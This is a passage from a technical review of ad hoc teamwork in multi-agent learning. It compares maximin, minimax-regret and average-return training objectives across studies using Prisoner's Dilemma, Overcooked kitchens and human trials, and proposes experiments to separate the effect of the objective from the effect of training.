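- **Compatibility:** with a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everybody. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other.
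- **Safety:** with anyone at all, it earns nearly the maximin value of the game.

The first criterion is low regret with the target class, meaning the partners the designer expects. The last is a maximin guarantee in case the designer is wrong about them. The designer still has to choose the target class, but doesn't have to specify how common its members are.

Their first algorithm met the criteria only for partners who choose actions from the same distribution in every round. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* extended the target class to partners who react to the last few rounds. Its algorithm, Manipulator, plays varied actions at the start and records how the partner responds to each recent history. If the responses fit the target class, Manipulator plays a best response to them. It can also play its part of an outcome that is good for both players and withhold the benefit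 when the partner doesn't play the other part. If its average return falls below the maximin value, it switches to the maximin policy.

The opening phase can be very long, because the number of recent histories grows exponentially with the partner's memory. If the partner reacts to the agent's last ten moves and the agent has three actions, there are 59,049 sequences to learn about. In tests on many kinds of games, Manipulator earned more with copies of itself than any other algorithm did. But Powers and Shoham averaged returns over the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, so the results leave out what the agent lost while learning. Those losses matter a great deal when the agent has only a few hours with its teammate.

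Limiting partners to a bounded memory doesn't exclude grim-trigger partners, who defect forever after the agent's first defection. Such a partner only needs to remember the previous round, and to defect if either player defected in it. The agent can distinguish this partner from one who always cooperates only by defecting, which ends the partner's cooperation for good. Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding such partners or comparing the agent with the best return still available after an arbitrary opening. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) also uses a standard that allows for an initial period of exploration.

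The relaxed standard is easier to meet, but only because it ignores some real losses. If L has left with the tools, nobody can earn anything, so the best return available after the worst opening is zero. An agent that opened with Right then has no regret under this standard, although it lost 10 in every round. Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result still applies under the relaxed standard, because with an open-ended partner the opening doesn't affect what each expert can earn in the long run.

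Powers and colleagues acknowledge that a safety guarantee can be exploited when interests differ. In the game of Chicken, both players get nothing if both dare, but if one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who knows that the agent insists on at least its maximin value of 1 can always dare, and the agent will yield. When the reward is fully shared, a partner gains nothing by exploiting the agent in this way.

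### Starting again and keeping track

Mistakes matter less if the partner starts afresh each episode. Li and Han (2024), in *Efficient Collaboration with Unknown Agents*, define ad hoc teamwork over many episodes with one unknown partner, whose policy is the same in each. The agent succeeds if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If L and R forget each day's play overnight, the agent may do badly for a whole day, but it then knows its partner. Its largest total regret is therefore $3.75T$ for $T$ rounds a day, however many days follow.

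Li and Han also show that an existing algorithm's regret need not grow with the number of policies on its list. When the true policy is on the list, the regret bound depends on the number of types instead. Partners of the same type have the same best response and best-response value, so splitting N into two partners who both stay away would not change the bound.

A partner may also change during an episode. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method meant to track such changes. Its designers trained a generative model on games between simulated partners and sorted the partners' styles into clusters. They then trained an agent with partners from each cluster, telling it which cluster its partner came from.

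With a new partner, TALENTS has to infer the cluster. It starts with equal weights on all $k$ clusters. Let $p_c(b_t)$ be the probability that cluster $c$'s model gave to the partner's actual action. The new weight is

$$w_{t+1}(c)=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_t(c)\,p_c(b_t)^{\eta}}{\sum_{c'}w_t(c')\,p_{c'}(b_t)^{\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{k}$$

The agent acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the largest weight. With $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the weights follow ordinary Bayesian updating. The method is called fixed share because a positive $\alpha$ divides part of the weight equally among the clusters in every round, so no cluster's weight gets close to zero.

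Suppose, as in the earlier version, that L, R and N each do their usual thing on only 80% of days. A partner stays away for 20 days and then goes left every day. Under ordinary Bayesian updating from equal weights, the weight on L takes another 20 days to catch up with the weight on N. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\eta=1$, it overtakes after one day. But a single accidental trip to the left by N would mislead the agent just as quickly.

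Fixed share comes with a bound on tracking regret, which compares the agent's choices with the best sequence of clusters that changes at most $m-1$ times. Over $T$ steps, with a suitable $\alpha$, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\left(m\ln k+m\ln\frac{T}{m}\right)}$$

so the average per step vanishes if changes are rare enough. The paper infers that, with an unfamiliar partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training.

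But the bound doesn't support this, because it limits the error in predicting the partner's moves and treats those moves as fixed. If the agent opens with Right and L quits, L's absence is easy to predict from then on, so the prediction error can be tiny while the agent earns nothing. The paper's setting of $\alpha=0.4$ also suits a partner who changes every few steps rather than once or twice in a game.

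In one cooking-game test, the designers replaced the partner halfway through. A version without weight sharing failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half than TALENTS did. This is good evidence that the method can adapt to a change of partner, but the change came at a set time and didn't depend on the agent's actions. In a kitchen with strictly divided duties, TALENTS scored between 34 and 57, depending on the training population, while a simpler agent trained directly on the same populations scored between 50 and 79. The paper attributes the lower scores to training with too many ineffective partners. It also acknowledges that the agent can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. A partner who quits over a mistake may not be among them.

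## What the experiments show

Researchers have trained agents under all three objectives and tested them with unfamiliar partners. They report the results as average return, lowest return, largest regret, or return as a share of the partner's best-response value. The choice of score can decide which objective looks best. In the small example, with S left out and L, R and N equally common, three policies compare as follows:

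| Agent's policy | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average share of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.33 | 0 | 6 | 33% |
| Alone | 3 | 3 | 7 | 60% |
| Left 5/8, Right 3/8 | 2.83 | 0 | 3.75 | 33% |

Each of the first three scores favours the policy that its own objective selects. The last column is harder to place. Wang and colleagues use this share as their main score, and its average over partners is

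$$\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,\frac{U(\pi,\sigma)}{U^*(\sigma)}$$

This is the Bayesian objective with each partner's weight divided by its best-response value. In the example, this has the effect of raising N's weight from a third to 56% and cutting L's to 17%, so working Alone wins clearly. In general, the objective favours agents that do well with partners for whom even the best response earns a low return. It is undefined for S, because the agent's return and the best-response value are both zero.

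A policy can also be scored by its lowest share of the best-response payoff across all partners. The highest-scoring policy goes Left 32% of the time, goes Right 23% and works Alone 45%. It earns at least 45% of the best-response payoff with each of the three partners. Neither maximin nor minimax regret selects this policy.

### A game small enough to solve

In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Villin and colleagues computed returns and learning steps exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. They trained agents with nine hand-written partners, including a pure cooperator, a pure defector, tit-for-tat and a random player. They then tested the agents with 512 partners that behaved similarly to those nine.

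| Trained for | Average, training | Lowest, training | Largest regret, training | Average, test | Lowest, test | Largest regret, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average return, equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Nothing (random play) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

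With the training partners, each objective does best on its own score. This has to happen if training works, so it tests the algorithm more than the objectives. The sizes of the trade-offs are more informative. Compared with equal weights, minimax regret lowers average return by 0.31 and the largest regret by 1.18. Maximin lowers average return by 0.85 and raises the lowest return by 1.00. The maximin agent never learned how to respond to cooperation, and its largest regret is higher than that of random play.

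With the test partners, maximin has both the highest average return and the highest minimum return. This is probably because of how Villin and colleagues generated these partners. A random change to a partner who always defects can only make it cooperate sometimes, and the same is true of a partner who answers defection with defection. An agent that mostly defects gains from every such change. The three average returns are within 0.4 of each other, so different test partners could easily have reversed the order.

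An agent trained only with copies of itself did worse than random play on all three scores, with both sets of partners. In this game, training with the wrong partners hurt performance more than choosing any of the three objectives did.

### Cooking with a fixed set of partners

Villin and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a cooking game with two cooks. Each cook sees only the area around it, and both get 20 points for every soup that either delivers. The networks trained with ten partners that had different preferences. Ten held-out partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with a different random seed, and a third set came from Melting Pot, a public suite of test scenarios for multi-agent learning. The scores below combine two kitchens, with standard errors from three training runs.

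| Partners and score | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, average return | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 209.7 ± 23.9 |
| Training, lowest return | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 96.8 ± 13.4 |
| Training, largest regret | 266.0 ± 7.9 | 230.7 ± 28.2 | 357.6 ± 16.1 |
| Held-out, average return | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 151.4 ± 19.5 |
| Held-out, lowest return | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 33.6 ± 5.9 |
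| Held-out, largest regret | 266.4 ± 10.1 | 248.2 ± 28.4 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Melting Pot, average return | 273.8 ± 4.9 | 206.8 ± 12.6 | 171.8 ± 21.1 |
| Melting Pot, lowest return | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 106.3 ± 9.3 |
| Melting Pot, largest regret | 118.0 ± 7.1 | 187.1 ± 13.0 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |

Equal weights come last in every row, but the first row undermines this as evidence against the objective. The equal-weights agent was trained to maximise average return with the training partners, yet the maximin agent's average with them was 57 points higher, or nearly three soups. Training therefore missed a better policy for the equal-weights objective, and this failure may also explain the agent's poor results with new partners. Its average return with held-out partners was no better than that of an agent trained by fictitious play (151.4 against 152.2), which had never played with the training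 partners.

Villin and colleagues suggest that minimax regret trails maximin because the regret agent relies on estimated best-response values, which may be too rough. They suggest that both beat equal weights because an adversary that keeps changing the weights may act as a curriculum, which leads the agent to try more kinds of behaviour and smooths its learning. In one kitchen, an agent trained with equal weights had a return close to zero in at least one pairing throughout training. An adversary would have moved weight to that pairing until the agent improved.

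If the second explanation is correct, the worst-case prior is a useful training method even for a designer who cares only about average return, and the table is weak evidence about which objective is right.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With held-out partners, the lowest returns for maximin and minimax regret are practically equal, and the minimax regret agent's lead on largest regret is less than one standard error. Maximin's lead on largest regret with the Melting Pot partners is between four and five standard errors, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. The maximin agent's lowest return fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with the held-out ones, so in this case its guarantee didn't extend far beyond the partners it trained with.

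### When training generates the partners

Worst-case training did much worse in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They tested their method, ROTATE, on a foraging task and five kitchens from Overcooked, with 9 to 13 test partners for each task. Some partners were hand-written programs, and others were trained in one of two ways. ROTATE and six rival methods had the same number of practice steps and six training runs each.

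One baseline follows ROTATE's framework but generates partners that minimise the agent's return. The table compares it with ROTATE, with PAIRED adapted to generate partners, and with CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' mixed-play method. The foraging scores are the percentage of food collected, and the other scores are average returns.

| Task | ROTATE | Return-minimising partners | PAIRED | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
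| Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 63.8 | 85.8 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 85.8 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 186.2 | 168.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 101.6 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 50.5 | 103.5 |

ROTATE performed best on five of the six tasks, both on average and with its least successful test partner. Its lead over CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination was too small to be conclusive.

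Training against return-minimising partners performed best only in Asymmetric Advantages. In that kitchen, each cook can make soup alone, and the two share only the pots on the counter between them. An agent that learns to ignore its partner can do well there, as it can by working Alone in the small example. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where an agent earns little without help, this training ranked last of the seven methods.

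The agent trained for the worst case also failed by that measure. With its worst test partner in foraging, it earned 15% of the best response's return, compared with 79% for ROTATE. In Forced Coordination, the figures were 16% and 47%. No other method had a lower minimum in either task.

This is compatible with Villin and colleagues' results because the two maximin agents prepared for different partners. Villin and colleagues' agent faced ten partners who had learned to cook, while Wang and colleagues' agent faced whatever partners lowered its return, including saboteurs.

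Whether a method uses regret doesn't predict its results either. PAIRED and ROTATE both generate partners that cause high regret, yet PAIRED came last in Cramped Room and second to last in Forced Coordination. Wang and colleagues suggest that PAIRED did poorly because it measures regret only from the start of the game, which allows sabotage, and trains all its learners together, which may prevent varied conventions from emerging. ROTATE's agent maximises its average return over the generated partners, so its success is stronger evidence for its method of generating partners than for minimax-regret policies.

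### What ROTATE's parts contribute

Wang and colleagues also changed ROTATE one part at a time, training each version three times. When the generator maximised plain regret from the start of the game, the agent did worse with test partners on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding a bonus for competence from the start narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. That bonus is the weaker of their two, so sabotage in states that only the agent reaches may be less of a problem in these kitchens than in their small sabotage game.

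Larger competence weights made the generated partners easier to work with and tended to raise the agent's returns in training, but they didn't always raise its returns with test partners. Test returns were highest with intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, and with higher weights on the other three tasks. An agent that practises only with very cooperative partners may not learn to handle difficult ones. Because the best weights differ between tasks, the designer has to tune them for each one.

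ROTATE keeps a collection of earlier partners, which helps the agent remember old conventions. Removing this collection lowered returns with test partners on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks hardly need a convention.

Wang and colleagues trained a fresh agent on ROTATE's final collection of partners, using all of them equally often from the start. It did about as well as ROTATE's own agent on three tasks but worse in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, although it had practised with the same partners under the same objective. The order in which an agent meets its partners can therefore matter on its own, which bears directly on Villin and colleagues' idea of a curriculum.

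### Changing the objective and little else

Lauffer and colleagues varied the objective and the set of allowed partners separately. In their small grid game, two players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, and neither can see where the other is. An adversary played the partner and tried either to lower the agent's return or to raise its regret. For each objective, they trained one agent with an unrestricted adversary and another with an adversary that had to be a best response to some possible teammate.

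They then froze the trained agents and searched for new partners that would expose their weaknesses. These partners also had to be best responses to some partner. One search looked for partners that produced low return, and the other for partners that produced high regret. The table gives the lower of each agent's scores from the two searches, on a scale where good cooperation earns nearly 1.

| Adversary's aim in training | Unrestricted partners | Best responses to someone |
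|---|---|---|
| Lower the agent's return | 0 | 0.72 |
| Raise the agent's regret | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Restricting the partners raised the score by 0.72 under the return objective and by 0.42 under regret. Switching from return to regret raised it by 0.42 without the restriction but only 0.12 with it. In this game, the choice of which partners to consider mattered more than the choice between return and regret. The scores come without error margins, so the gap of 0.12 may be noise.

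Lauffer and colleagues also searched without restriction for partners that lower the agent's return. This search reduced every agent's return to zero, however good the agent was, so the test could not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Partner S causes the same tie under maximin.

Restricted searches can also mislead, because they may miss the worst partner and make an agent look more robust than it is. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.96 against the search for low return but only 0.16 against the search for high regret. The partner found by the second search was also meant to be a best response to some policy, so a thorough search for low return would have found it or a worse one.

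Chaudhary and colleagues changed only the adversary's objective in GOAT, their method of searching a frozen model of cooperative partners. In a kitchen where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes, the agent did better with a simulated human when the adversary maximised regret than when it minimised return. The return-minimising adversary mostly stayed in one region of the model, where it found partners such as a cook who stands still in a corner. This cook closely resembles N. The regret-maximising adversary moved between regions as the agent improved.

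You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, found the opposite. They adapted MAESTRO, which chooses environments and co-players together, to Overcooked, using 6,000 generated kitchens and frozen earlier copies of the agent as partners. Their version trains most on the pairs of kitchen and partner with the lowest return. In all five test kitchens, it scored higher with a simulated human than an otherwise similar regret-based version did. Replacing regret with low return also improved an older environment-design method that uses no separate partners. Each result comes from three training runs.

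Regret does take coordination into account in a shared task, contrary to what You et al. argue, because a failure to coordinate lowers the agent's return while the best-response value stays the same. Two features of their setup explain the result better. A program checked that every kitchen was solvable, and most of the partners had learned to cook, so a low return usually meant that there was something to learn. They also relied on estimates of regret, which may have been inaccurate.

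On this reading, selecting practice partners by low return works well when all of them are useful, and selecting by regret works better when some are not. The two studies differ in other ways, including their simulated humans, and neither includes the other's version of the test.

### A test with people

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested GOAT with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six rounds of Overcooked, one with each of six agents, in random order. The study used two kitchens, and each agent played about 20 games in each. For every game, the software picked a version of the agent from one of five training runs, so a single lucky run can't explain the result.

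The most relevant comparison is with GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' method, which draws partners at random from the kind of model that GOAT searches. GAMMA therefore roughly represents a Bayesian objective with a fitted prior, and GOAT a regret objective. Both were tested with real people as the new partners. In the kitchen with two kinds of soup, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were near the maximum.

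A gap of 38% is large, but the reported probability of seeing such a difference by chance is implausibly small, at about $10^{-16}$ for GAMMA and about $10^{-180}$ for CoMeDi. Twenty or even forty games per agent can't realistically produce such small probabilities. The tests probably counted something smaller than a game, such as single moments of play, as independent observations. If so, they provide little evidence about whether the gap would hold with other people.

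The study had no agent trained to maximise its lowest return, so it doesn't show how people would get on with a maximin agent. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their agents with programs that imitate recorded human players. The agent trained against return-minimising partners scored 0.73 in Asymmetric Advantages and 0.25 in Forced Coordination, relative to what the imitations earn with copies of themselves. ROTATE scored 0.70 and 0.61. The pattern is the same as with the other test partners, but an imitation may not adapt to the agent as a person would.

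### Other explanations for the differences

The error margins in these studies reflect how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training and tested the new agents with the same partners. Villin and colleagues kept both sets of ten partners fixed across runs. Wang and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling training runs separately for each test partner. Neither calculation covers how the results would vary with different partners, which is the most important uncertainty in ad hoc teamwork.

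The choice of test partners can also favour a method. Some of Wang and colleagues' test partners came from ordinary training with different random seeds. Fictitious Co-Play, one of the six rival methods, trains its agent with partners made in much the same way. It did especially well with those test partners and was weaker with the others, so a different mixture would have changed its average.

Villin and colleagues' regret agent also needed more computation than the equal-weights agent, because it required estimating a best response to each of ten partners and to a copy of the agent. These estimates took 10 million steps each, or 110 million in total, while the agent itself trained for at most 40 million. Even part of that extra computation might have helped the equal-weights agent reach its own objective.

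The kitchens may not distinguish between the three objectives. If one policy is a best response to every partner, all three objectives select it, and any difference in scores must come from training. Cramped Room may be close to this case. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of policies there to be as incompatible as possible, while keeping each policy a best response to some partner. Members of different pairs still scored 240 together, as much as with their own partners.

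Agents can still fail in such a kitchen. One self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner who walked around the kitchen in the opposite direction. An agent that gives way could work with both kinds of partner, so the low score reflects a gap in what that agent learned rather than a conflict that an objective has to settle.

### An experiment that would isolate the objective

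The simplest way to separate the objective from the training is to let all three objectives choose from the same policies. A designer could collect a pool of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ from every available training method and have each one play with every training partner. The maximin choice from the pool is then the lottery with probabilities $w_i$ that solves

$$\max_{w}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i} w_i\,U(\pi_i,\sigma)$$

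The designer would compute the minimax-regret lottery from the same table of returns, using the best return anyone has achieved with each partner as the best-response value for that partner. The Bayesian choice is the policy with the highest weighted average. All of these are quick to compute. Apart from errors in measuring the returns, each objective's choice scores at least as well on that objective with the training partners as the other choices do, so the problem in Villin and colleagues' first row can't arise. Any difference in performance with new partners then comes from the choice of objective.

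The designer should repeat this with many separately built partner sets and count each set as one observation. The tasks need at least two conventions, with the agent having to commit to one early, and partners with unequal best-response values. Otherwise the objectives lead to the same choice. Some sets should include a partner like N, and in some tasks working alone should earn almost nothing. The designer should report all four scores for every choice.

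A second test would measure the effect of the curriculum. Villin and colleagues could take their maximin agent and continue training it with equal weights until its average return stops rising. If it then keeps its high returns with held-out partners, the order of practice explains most of its lead over the original equal-weights agent. If its lowest return with those partners drops towards 33.6, the objective itself explains the lead.
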